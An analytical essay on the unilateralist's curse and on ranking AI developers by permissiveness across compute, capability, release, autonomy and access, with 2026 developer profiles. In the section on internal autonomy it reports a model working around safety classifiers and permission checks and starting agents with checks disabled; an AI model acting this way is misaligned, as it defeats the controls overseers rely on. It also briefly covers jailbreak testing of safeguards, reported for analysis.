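# Is there a most permissive AI developer? Caution and risk-taking on several dimensions at once

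## The unilateralist's curse and its single yes-or-no decision

The unilateralist's curse is a problem in group decision-making that arises when each of several well-meaning actors can take a risky step without the consent of the rest. Their judgments of the step will differ, and one favourable judgment is enough for it to happen, so harmful steps happen more often than the typical member of the group would allow. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) described the problem and built a small mathematical model of it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. In a hypothetical example from the paper, twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulfate aerosols, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead. The paper also gives a real example from nineteenth-century Australia, where many people could have introduced wild rabbits. In 1859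 a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

The curse seems to apply naturally to AI developers, since several companies can each build powerful systems, they disagree about the danger, and none needs the others' permission. An online *Summary* of the argument that power-seeking AI poses an existential risk applies it this way, suggesting that as more people become able to build advanced systems, "the most optimistic and least cautious" of them may be the ones who deploy. That phrase assumes that someone fits the description. In the 2016 model someone always does, because of how the model describes the decision.

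### The model

N actors are each considering the same initiative. Its true value, V∗, is positive if the initiative would serve the common good and negative if it would harm it. Nobody knows V∗, so each actor relies on an estimate, equal to V∗ plus a random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, with cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x.

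Suppose the initiative is harmful, so that V∗ is negative. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if its error is large enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means larger than −V∗. The chance of staying below that is F(−V∗). For nothing to happen, all N actors must stay below it, and because the errors are independent the chance of that is F(−V∗) multiplied by itself N times. The chance P that at least one actor goes ahead is whatever remains:

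P = 1 − F(−V∗)^N

Take V∗ = −1 and let the errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation one, so that the harm is about as big as a typical error. Then F(1) is 0.841. A single actor makes the mistake 16% of the time. With four actors the chance is 1 − 0.841^4, or about 50%, and with five it is 58%. (Bostrom and colleagues describe the figure as passing 50% at four actors. To one decimal place it is 49.9%, so strictly the fifth actor takes it over the line.)

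| Number of actors | Chance that someone acts when V∗ = −1 | Average size of the largest error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 0 |
| 2 | 29% | 0.56 |
| 4 | 50% | 1.03 |
| 5 | 58% | 1.16 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.54 |
| 20 | 97% | 1.87 |

Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) proved in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper behind the article, that the chance of at least one of N agents taking a harmful action approaches certainty as N grows. The only exception is when there is a limit to how much anyone can misjudge the action's value and the harm is greater than that limit.

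If an initiative is good, with a V∗ of +1, the group loses the benefit only if every actor wrongly holds back, which happens about once in ten thousand cases for five actors. The group is biased towards acting because any one actor can go ahead even if all the others decline.

All the actors in the model want the common good, and their estimates are right on average. According to the 2013 paper, the problem would remain even if their errors tended to be too pessimistic. As long as an over-optimistic error is possible, adding actors raises the chance that someone proceeds, although in medium-sized groups this effect and the pessimism may roughly cancel out.

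### Why the highest estimate decides

When anyone can act alone, an initiative goes ahead if the most optimistic agent thinks it is a good idea, as Armstrong (2012) notes in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*. The outcome therefore depends on the highest estimate of the initiative's value, not the average. The average of many independent estimates is usually a good guide to the truth, which is the idea behind Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result on why majorities of moderately competent people tend to be right. The highest estimate tends to be too high, and the last column of the table shows by how much. With four actors, the largest error averages 1.03, just enough to make an initiative worth −1 look harmless to the actor who makes that error.

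Economists already knew the same effect in auctions as the winner's curse. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, traced the idea to three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who in 1971 were looking into the poor returns on drilling rights in the Gulf of Mexico. The oil under a tract is worth about the same to every bidder, but their estimates of its value differ. The company with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, so the winner is likely to have overestimated. Thaler also recounts an experiment by Max Bazerman and William Samuelson, who auctioned jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8, to business students in 48 sealed-bid auctions. The students' estimates averaged only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, which shows that a group can be too pessimistic on average and still leave the decision to someone who is too optimistic.

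Experience helps bidders avoid the winner's curse, up to a point. Kagel and Levin's *Winner's Curse*, a short encyclopedia entry, reports that people in laboratory auctions who had learned to avoid the curse against a few rivals fell into it again when there were more. Oil companies seem to have done better. Porter and his co-authors studied US offshore leases from 1954 to 1970 and found that the bidders knew of the curse and largely allowed for it. But an oil company that overpays bears the loss itself and can see it in its accounts, while a unilateralist's mistake affects everybody and the unilateralist may never bear or see a comparable loss.

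The effect also works in reverse. When every member of a group must agree to an initiative, any one of them can block it, so the outcome depends on the most pessimistic estimate. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of vetoes by the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, though they grant that national interest explains some of these vetoes.

### Three ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which an actor who could proceed alone should become less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to comply with it.

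The actors can share their data and reasoning before anyone decides. If they pool everything, their best estimate in the simple model is the average of their individual estimates. For five actors facing V∗ = −1, that average is positive only about 1% of the time, while the chance that at least one individual estimate is positive is 58%. In practice, pooling can fail because the actors may not know who the others are, the information itself may be dangerous, and well-informed people often still disagree.

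An actor who cannot talk to the others can still raise its own threshold for acting, much as careful bidders bid less than their estimate. The actor asks what it would believe about the initiative if it learned that its own estimate was the highest, and proceeds only if the initiative still looks good. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best common threshold for a case in which initiatives are as likely to be good as bad and their true values vary as much as the errors in estimating them. The threshold is zero for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. Four actors who follow this rule take a step worth −1 about 9% of the time, compared with 50% if they all used a threshold of zero. However, they also miss a step worth +1 about 6% of the time, which almost never happens with a threshold of zero.

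*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online reply, takes this point further, arguing that the curse in its strong form afflicts only actors who naively follow their own estimate. A rational altruist knows that its choice matters only if nobody else acts, and that if nobody else acts, the others have probably seen reasons against acting. But it cannot always hold back for this reason, because if everyone did, inaction would carry no information. The reply finds an equilibrium in which actors with a favourable impression proceed only some of the time. In one example, fifteen actors have impressions that are right 75% of the time, and they want the step to happen if it is more likely good than bad. On the reply's assumptions, each actor with a favourable impression should proceed with a probability of about 15%. If the step is harmful, someone then takes it about 43% of the time, compared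 with 99% for naive actors and under 2% for a majority vote. Rationality therefore weakens the curse considerably, but is much less effective than finding out what the others think.

The remaining way is for actors to keep their own opinions but defer to the group when acting. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one party removes the bias. Letting the tallest person decide, for example, would lower the five-actor figure to 16%, the same as for a single judge. A majority vote would lower it to about 3%. Actors can also defer to existing laws and customs or make new arrangements, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they held off recombinant DNA research until a conference at Asilomar could agree on guidelines. National law has a limit, because if countries set their own rules, the one with the most favourable view of an initiative is the most likely to permit it, and the curse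 recurs among countries.

All three are open to a historical objection. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals who defied their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among those with access to them. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the curse may have done good on balance by offsetting an older and stronger bias towards obedience. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that society often has its own safeguards. For example, a researcher can move a doubtful drug candidate forward because later trials are meant to catch the bad ones. He expects the curse to matter most where such safeguards are missing, as with rare disasters, weakly regulated fields and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all of these categories.

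### One step, one number, and the same value whoever acts

So there is a fair case that the curse applies to AI. It is less clear that the model fits, because the model makes three assumptions about the decision.

The unilateralist's curse describes a decision with one step. The initiative either happens or does not, and a second actor who joins in changes nothing. Publishing a secret fits this description, and releasing rabbits into the wild roughly fits it.

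The model of the unilateralist's curse uses one number for the value of an initiative. In an endnote to the working paper, Bostrom and colleagues allow the common good to depend on how wellbeing is distributed, and even on things other than wellbeing. An initiative can therefore have many kinds of consequences, but each actor must weigh them and arrive at a single figure.

The 2016 model also assumes that an action has the same value whoever takes it. Aerosols, for example, cool the planet equally well whichever country releases them. AI developers may doubt that this holds for them, since each may believe that a powerful system is safer in its own hands. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds on that belief in a model of an AI race between two rivals, and calls the result the "Unilateralist's Curse". In this model, an actor that trusts its own safety work more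 than its rival's becomes more willing to move first as the harm from a catastrophe increases. The most worried actor may therefore race the hardest. This mechanism differs from the 2016 one, which puts the most optimistic actor first. If the value does depend on who acts, a high estimate is also weaker evidence of a large error, since an actor may rate its own step highly because that step really is less dangerous.

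Together, the three assumptions allow the actors to be ranked by their estimates, from lowest to highest. Suppose five actors estimate the value of a step at −1.8, −1.1, −0.6, −0.3 and +0.2. Only the fifth goes ahead. The other four are already holding back, so the step would stop only if the fifth were persuaded to be more careful. Because everyone uses the same cutoff of zero, a less optimistic actor never proceeds when the most optimistic one holds back. The estimates alone determine which actor is the most optimistic, and that actor is always the last who would need to hold back.

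Bostrom and colleagues write that value in practice is seldom in the form of "easily manipulable and comparable scalar quantities", meaning single numbers on one scale. They mention this only once, to explain why actors may be unable to calculate the right threshold, and do not apply it to the model itself. Much of the model works without such numbers, since the formula needs only the chance that each actor says yes, and a majority vote needs only the verdicts. But a verdict doesn't show how far an actor is from the threshold. Without comparable numbers, two actors who both favour a step cannot be ranked by optimism, and the phrase "most optimistic" loses its meaning.

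The assumption of a single yes-or-no decision is harder to relax. A developer decides how much computing power to train with, what abilities to aim for, how widely to release the result, how much the system may do unsupervised and which users get which version. Suppose one company trains the largest model in the world and lets customers use it only through a service the company monitors, while another trains a much smaller model and publishes it for anyone to download and modify. Each might think the other's choice irresponsible. It is unclear which company is more permissive, or whose estimate decides what happens, because there is no single step to which both have said yes or no.

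## Five choices a developer makes separately

The company that trains the largest model and the company that publishes a smaller one have each made several choices, and a comparison has to consider them one at a time. The five that matter most here are dimensions, meaning choices whose settings run from cautious to permissive. Only one of the five can be measured in ordinary numbers.

| Dimension | What a higher setting means | Unit | Kind of scale |
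|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More arithmetic goes into training a model | FLOP | Numerical |
| Capability target | The developer aims for harder or more dangerous abilities | Test scores or thresholds in each field | Ordered within a field, but not across fields |
| Release breadth | The model goes further from the developer | Levels, from internal use to published weights | Ordered |
| Autonomy granted | The model does more without a person's approval | Levels, set by the role left to the user | Ordered |
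| Access tiers | More groups of users get more capabilities, with fewer safeguards | Pairs of a user group and a capability | Not fully ordered |

### What each scale measures

Training compute is the easiest to quantify. It is measured in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as additions or multiplications. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and training xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26, about 22 times as much. The other four scales don't allow ratios like this. The compute figures are rough, though, because many developers don't disclose how much they used. When Epoch AI lacks the details, it sometimes estimates compute from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

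It is also unclear which compute to count, and a developer might look restrained under one definition but not another. The usual figure covers only the final training run, but developers also use compute for experiments. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, experiments took up most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. And if a large model writes the training data for a small one, the small model's total could arguably include the compute used to train the large one.

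A developer's capability target is what it is trying to make its models able to do. Tests and thresholds can rank targets within one field. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons, and the higher one if it could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. But there is no common unit for comparing thresholds in biology with thresholds in hacking, so a developer that aims high in one field and low in the other has no single position. Models can also turn out more capable than their developer intended. Anthropic's models beat specialised protein models at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's shell, although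 Anthropic did not explicitly train them to do this.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) provides the standard scale for release breadth. It has six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access through the developer's own site or app, access through an API (an interface for customers' own software), downloadable weights, and fully open, with the training data and code also published. The levels are ordered, but the scale doesn't measure the distance between them, so nobody can say whether moving from an API to downloadable weights is a bigger step than moving from closed to hosted. Staged release also fits awkwardly, because it describes timing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, so the model's position on the scale changed during that period.

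Release breadth, as used here, measures how much control the developer has given up, so a higher level does not always mean more users. *Beyond Release*, by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), distinguishes release (what a developer makes available) from access (what people can actually use). Anyone may download Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but running it takes at least eight specialised chips costing about $200,000 in total, not including servers. A free chatbot with closed weights can reach far more people.

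Autonomy applies to agents, AI systems that use tools to take actions. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define it as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without the user's involvement, and they name five levels after the role that remains for the user. Their running example is a request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI:

- Operator: the user plans the work, and the agent suggests search queries or summarises a page when asked.
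- Collaborator: the two divide the tasks between them, and the user can edit the plan or take over at any time.
- Consultant: the agent leads and asks the user for preferences and expertise along the way.
- Approver: the agent comes back only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action.
- Observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

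The levels are again ranked, with no measured distance between them. Such scales are older than AI agents, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels, traces them back to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely operated undersea equipment. How long an agent works on its own is a more precise measure of autonomy but a less faithful one, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner even if no one has granted it less autonomy. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, works before it stops or someone interrupts it. The median was about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

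Access tiers are the hardest choice to rank by permissiveness. An access scheme is in effect a list of pairs, each consisting of a group of users and something that group may do. One scheme is at least as permissive as another if its list includes every pair on the other's. Suppose developer A lets vetted security firms hunt for exploitable software flaws and keeps advanced biology from everyone, while developer B opens advanced biology to vetted researchers and refuses the security firms. Each list has a pair the other lacks, so neither scheme is more permissive. Counting the pairs would not help, because it would treat all capabilities and groups as equally important.

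### Can one setting move while another stays put?

The five dimensions form ten pairs. The two choices in a pair are separate if a developer can change one while holding the other fixed. One real case is enough to show that this is possible, though not that it is easy or common.

Six of the ten pairs pass because a developer largely settles compute and capability during training, and can then change release, autonomy and access on the finished model. OpenAI, for example, first offered its image generator DALL·E 2 through a hosted service and moved to an API seven months later. Feng and colleagues change only the user's role across the five versions of their example, and keep the model, tools and operating environment the same. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents. Almost all of them run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's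 Gemini models, yet they range from the lowest autonomy level to the highest.

A developer can also change the model while keeping access restricted to the same group. When Anthropic replaced Claude Mythos Preview with Mythos 5 in June 2026, the organisations that already had the old model could move to the new one.

That leaves compute against capability, and the three pairs among release, autonomy and access.

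### Compute and capability

Each new generation of GPT models had been roughly a hundred times larger in scale than the one before, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* recounts, and on that trend GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP. Instead OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, and GPT-5 was still better at many useful tasks, including coding and search. (OpenAI has not published the figures, so this is an estimate.)

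Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in how developers train models. In pre-training, a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, in part through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at problems. Developers previously used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Around September 2024, they found ways to make post-training far more productive by teaching models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that this let developers reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustration, a model that had cost $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train could be matched for $20 million plus the same $2 million, using about nine-tenths less training compute overall.

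OpenAI could presumably have used the new methods on a model as big as GPT-4.5 and produced an even better model. According to Epoch AI, it didn't because this would have taken more time, data and experiments than it could manage with rivals close behind. The total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher than for GPT-4.5. The case therefore shows that a model can be more capable with less compute in its final training run, but it is weak evidence that a developer can make progress with less compute overall.

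Developers can also raise capability after training by using more compute each time the model runs. Reasoning models do this by working through a problem at length, so Epoch AI does not infer their training compute from their scores. Solaiman and colleagues mention another method, combining many calls to a weaker model to match a stronger one, though it has limits. A developer's promise to cap training FLOP would therefore do little to limit what its models could do.

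### One model, different users

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone. Claude Mythos 5, with the same weights, went at first to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners* put the programme at roughly 200 organisations in more than 15 countries. (Anthropic later suspended both models for a time after a US order, and then restored them.)

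The difference is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that check requests to Fable 5. If a request appears to involve cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. The classifiers also cover help with building frontier language models. Anthropic reported that they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Fable 5 scores about as well as Mythos 5 on tests that don't trigger them, and about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests that do.

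The tiers in this scheme can't all be ranked from least to most permissive, because two of them each allow something that the other blocks on the same model. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for Glasswing partners. It planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for a second group, made up of selected biology researchers, while leaving the cyber safeguards in place.

Three months later Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version and added another route. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity. It also describes Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. Claude Security runs on Mythos 5.1 and is open to every customer on the Enterprise plan, although only vetted users can work with Mythos 5.1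 directly. A much larger group gets part of the restricted capability, in a form that limits what they can do with it. OpenAI has a comparable scheme for its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

Access and capability are separate here only as long as the safeguards hold, because the capability exists once training ends and the tiers control only who can use it. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats the safeguards whatever the request, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Theft would be worse, because a thief who had the weights could run the model without any classifiers. Anthropic thinks a highly capable state that made a determined attempt would have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos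 5's biological capabilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

### Who gets the model first

Tiers can also be temporary, as when a developer plans to release a model to everybody but gives it to some people earlier. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for cybersecurity, where the same AI model can help a software vendor fix a flaw or a criminal exploit it.

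The game has three players, a lab, a defender and an adversary. The lab moves first and picks a window of W rounds, each a week long. If W = 0, the release is public and both sides get the new model immediately. With a longer window, the defender gets it immediately and the adversary waits W rounds. The lab can also impose an embargo, which leaves both sides with the previous model. The defender and adversary then race over up to three software flaws for 48 rounds. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. The adversary only has to write an exploit, either after finding the flaw or by working backward from the defender's patch. The chance that each attempt at finding, writing or testing succeeds depends on which AI model the player has.

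The lab wants to maximise

U = u − c × ℓ

where u is the defender's welfare (mostly the damage from attacks, counted as a negative number), ℓ is the number of rounds for which the adversary goes without the new model, and c is what each of those rounds costs the lab.

Landolt and colleagues took the speed of patching from industry data, which put the average time to fix a flaw at about 63 days. Nobody has measured the success rates, so they prompted GPT-5.1 to estimate them from benchmark results while playing five different security professionals. The estimated chance of writing a working exploit in a given week rose from 14% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 26% with Claude Mythos Preview, and the chance of writing a patch rose from 24% to 31%.

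The average wait for a step is one divided by its success rate, so these estimates roughly indicate who would reach a single flaw first. The table shows the total waits, excluding exploits copied from a patch.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Adversary has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
|---|---|---|
| Both (public release) | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Neither (embargo) | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
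| Defender only (pre-release) | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

The defender comes out ahead only in the last row. The full game gives a similar result. When both sides always have the same model, upgrading both from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview raises the attack frequency from 0.27 to 0.34 per round and leaves the defender's welfare almost unchanged, at −13.2 compared with −13.8. For the step from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview with two flaws in play, the lab's best choice is a 24-week pre-release window. Compared with a public release, this improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 and lowers the attack frequency to 0.27. When Landolt and colleagues varied the success rates to reflect disagreement among the AI experts, some form of pre-release was best in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models compared.

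The direction of this result is more believable than the 24-week figure. With one flaw instead of two, the best window is 12 weeks. The length also depends on c, which can't be determined from public data. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05, so a 24-week delay reduces the lab's payoff by 1.2, well below the welfare gain. At 0.15, the reduction would be 3.6, more than the gain, and the lab would do better with an immediate public release than with a 24-week window, though a shorter window might still be worthwhile. The model also has only one lab, so no competitor can release something similar during the window. Still, there is some real-world evidence that a head start is useful. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, about ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

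Public release and pre-release both end with the AI model available to everyone and differ only in who has it before then, so the order of access is a separate choice from whether to release. More caution also doesn't always mean more safety. In this theoretical model, the defender is safer with a pre-release than with an embargo, even though an embargo is the most cautious of the three policies.

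### What open weights take away

A developer that keeps its model on its own servers can still vary release, autonomy and access independently. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and Perplexity's Comet browser are both public but differ in autonomy. ChatGPT Agent asks for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for a purchase, while Comet carries on by itself once started. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent between the collaborator and approver levels and Comet between approver and observer. Autonomy can also vary within a single access tier. Claude Code asks the user to approve every action by default, but users can switch this off without changing tiers. New users let it run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%.

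Solaiman treats which groups get access as a further decision, beyond the choice of hosted, API or downloadable release. That decision is hard to enforce with downloadable weights because approved users can pass the files on. Stability AI meant to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, starting with a hosted version, but the weights leaked after 12 days. A fully open release, by definition, cannot restrict access. People who download a model can also remove its content filters, and since they build their own agent around it, they decide how much it does without approval.

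The test has an exception when a developer publishes a model's weights. The developer can then no longer set autonomy or access tiers for that model, and anyone with the hardware can choose the most permissive setting on both. If the developer scores as cautious on those two dimensions, its caution applies only to its own products.

### Autonomy inside the company and autonomy for customers

A developer decides how much autonomy its products have when working for customers and how much its models have when working for its own staff, often before any release. The public record covers customer use much better. Staufer and colleagues, for instance, include only products that the public can use.

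A developer's internal use of its models can differ a great deal from what it offers customers, so judging it by its public product can be misleading. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, including for AI research. Fable 5's customers get a weaker model when they ask for help building frontier language models, because Anthropic worries about speeding up other developers.

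Anthropic reports that Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks set by its own staff doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Models sometimes take more autonomy than anyone granted. Anthropic's internal monitoring caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting further agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs monitored, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. Any description of a developer therefore needs two entries for the autonomy it grants, and neither guarantees what the models will do.

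### How the choices pull on one another

One objection to treating these five choices separately is that they usually go together. More compute makes models more capable, greater capability makes autonomy worthwhile, and developers use access tiers because some capabilities are dangerous. If these links were strong enough, one dimension would predict the other four, and the most permissive developer would be the one with the most powerful model.

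These choices are partly linked. Epoch AI can estimate compute from benchmark scores only because the two are related. It expected GPT-5 to be an exception in using less compute than GPT-4.5, and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more, because post-training was growing so fast that it would soon account for a large share of total compute. Developers have also tended to release more capable models less openly. Among the language models that Solaiman surveyed up to 2022, those with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly towards the open end, and the more powerful ones were mostly closed. Serving customers also takes compute, and Anthropic at first included Fable 5 in its subscriptions for only two weeks because it was unsure that it had the capacity to meet demand.

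The link between capability and autonomy is probably the strongest. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) sets a scheme by Feng and colleagues beside one by Morris and co-authors, in which higher levels of autonomy go with more general AI. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their proposed test of autonomy also partly measures capability. They would run an agent without any human help, then add help in steps until it passes. An agent that needs a lot of help counts as having low autonomy, but the test can't easily show whether it needs help because its designers made it ask or because it isn't very good.

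Other evidence suggests that capability and autonomy are only loosely linked. Anthropic found that the longest stretches people let Claude Code run rose smoothly, rather than jumping with each new model as they should have if capability alone determined them. It attributes the rise partly to users' growing trust and to product improvements, and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. A developer can also err in the other direction by giving a mediocre agent full autonomy, although Feng and colleagues note that this can work well for simple, well-defined tasks.

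The five dimensions are distinct but not independent. A developer that trains a more capable model will feel some pressure to be more permissive about what the model does, but may also have stronger reasons to be cautious about who uses it. Even a strong link between two dimensions therefore need not produce a single ranking of developers from most cautious to most permissive.

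## What developers' profiles looked like in 2026

A developer's profile is its settings on the five dimensions. Profiles differ widely among the eight developers compared here, which are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI (now part of SpaceX), Z.ai (the Chinese company that makes the GLM models), Mistral (a French company), and Safe Superintelligence (a start-up co-founded in 2024 by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist).

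### The most chips and the largest training run

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five of these developers had at the end of 2025, for research, training and serving customers combined. The unit is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Developer | Capacity in H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
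| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's figure is fairly reliable, because the company disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts and Epoch AI could convert that into a number of chips. Anthropic's depends on a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that its rival had 1.4 gigawatts, or about three-quarters as much. Reported spending suggests a wider gap. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Anthropic spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion. The spending gap may be wider because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips. For Google and Meta, the main uncertainty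 is how much of the parent company's hardware goes to the AI lab.

Total capacity is only a rough guide to training compute, because much of that capacity goes to serving customers. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and customers in 2025, while Anthropic spent most of its budget on research and training. If the same shares held at the end of the year, OpenAI had about 870,000 H100 equivalents for research and Anthropic had at least 600,000, so the two were closer in research compute than in total capacity.

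The developers rank differently on estimates of the compute used to train individual models. xAI had the least capacity of the five but trained the largest model on record, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate it labels speculative, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25. It has no figure for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

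All these models date from 2025, and developers have disclosed little about their training runs since. The compute used in the largest runs has been growing about fivefold a year. On that trend, the largest run in mid-2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP. No public estimate puts any run at that size, so xAI may have lost its lead without outsiders knowing.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), xAI agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its reported cloud bill for all of 2025.

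### What the developers are aiming for

OpenAI is one of the few companies that publish a capability target anyone could check. In September 2026, it announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

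For most of the other developers, the best evidence is what their models can already do, though this may be more or less than the developer intended. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, reports that Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws across virtually every major operating system and browser, and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance. The index also covers the limits developers set for themselves. xAI has published danger thresholds, but the index found no procedure linking a breach to a deployment decision. Z.ai has published no safety framework.

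### Similar models, different release decisions

In April 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had models with similar hacking abilities but released them differently. The UK's AI Security Institute found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to be the best model in the world on individual cyber tasks, and about as good as Anthropic's Mythos, or slightly worse, at carrying out an attack. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public. OpenAI released a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone and relied on safeguards to block dangerous requests from users it hadn't vetted, as Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports.

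OpenAI was clearly more permissive than Anthropic on release breadth in this case. The two were closer on access tiers, since both reserved the most dangerous help for selected users. By June, Anthropic had moved towards OpenAI's approach by releasing Fable 5 to the public with its own safeguards. Google DeepMind also has a trusted-access programme, Fairwind, which appears in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

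Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Anthropic still refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract.

Several developers release different models in different ways. Google DeepMind's *Gemini* page lists its hosted Gemini models alongside Gemma, a family of open models. In August 2025, OpenAI published the weights of two smaller models (*Introducing gpt-oss*), and xAI posted the weights of its older Grok-2. Meta became known for open weights with Llama, but its personal agent Muse is a hosted service. Mistral and Z.ai publish the weights of leading models, including Mistral Large 3 (*Introducing Mistral 3*, December 2025) and Z.ai's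 GLM-5.3. A single entry for a company's release breadth can therefore mislead unless it names the model.

Developers don't always control whether their models are available. The US Commerce Department issued the order against Fable 5 within days of the model's release, and similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol model. A model's absence from the market in those weeks isn't evidence that its developer had become more cautious.

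### How much the models do unsupervised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all published figures on their internal use of AI in the autumn of 2026, but they measured different things.

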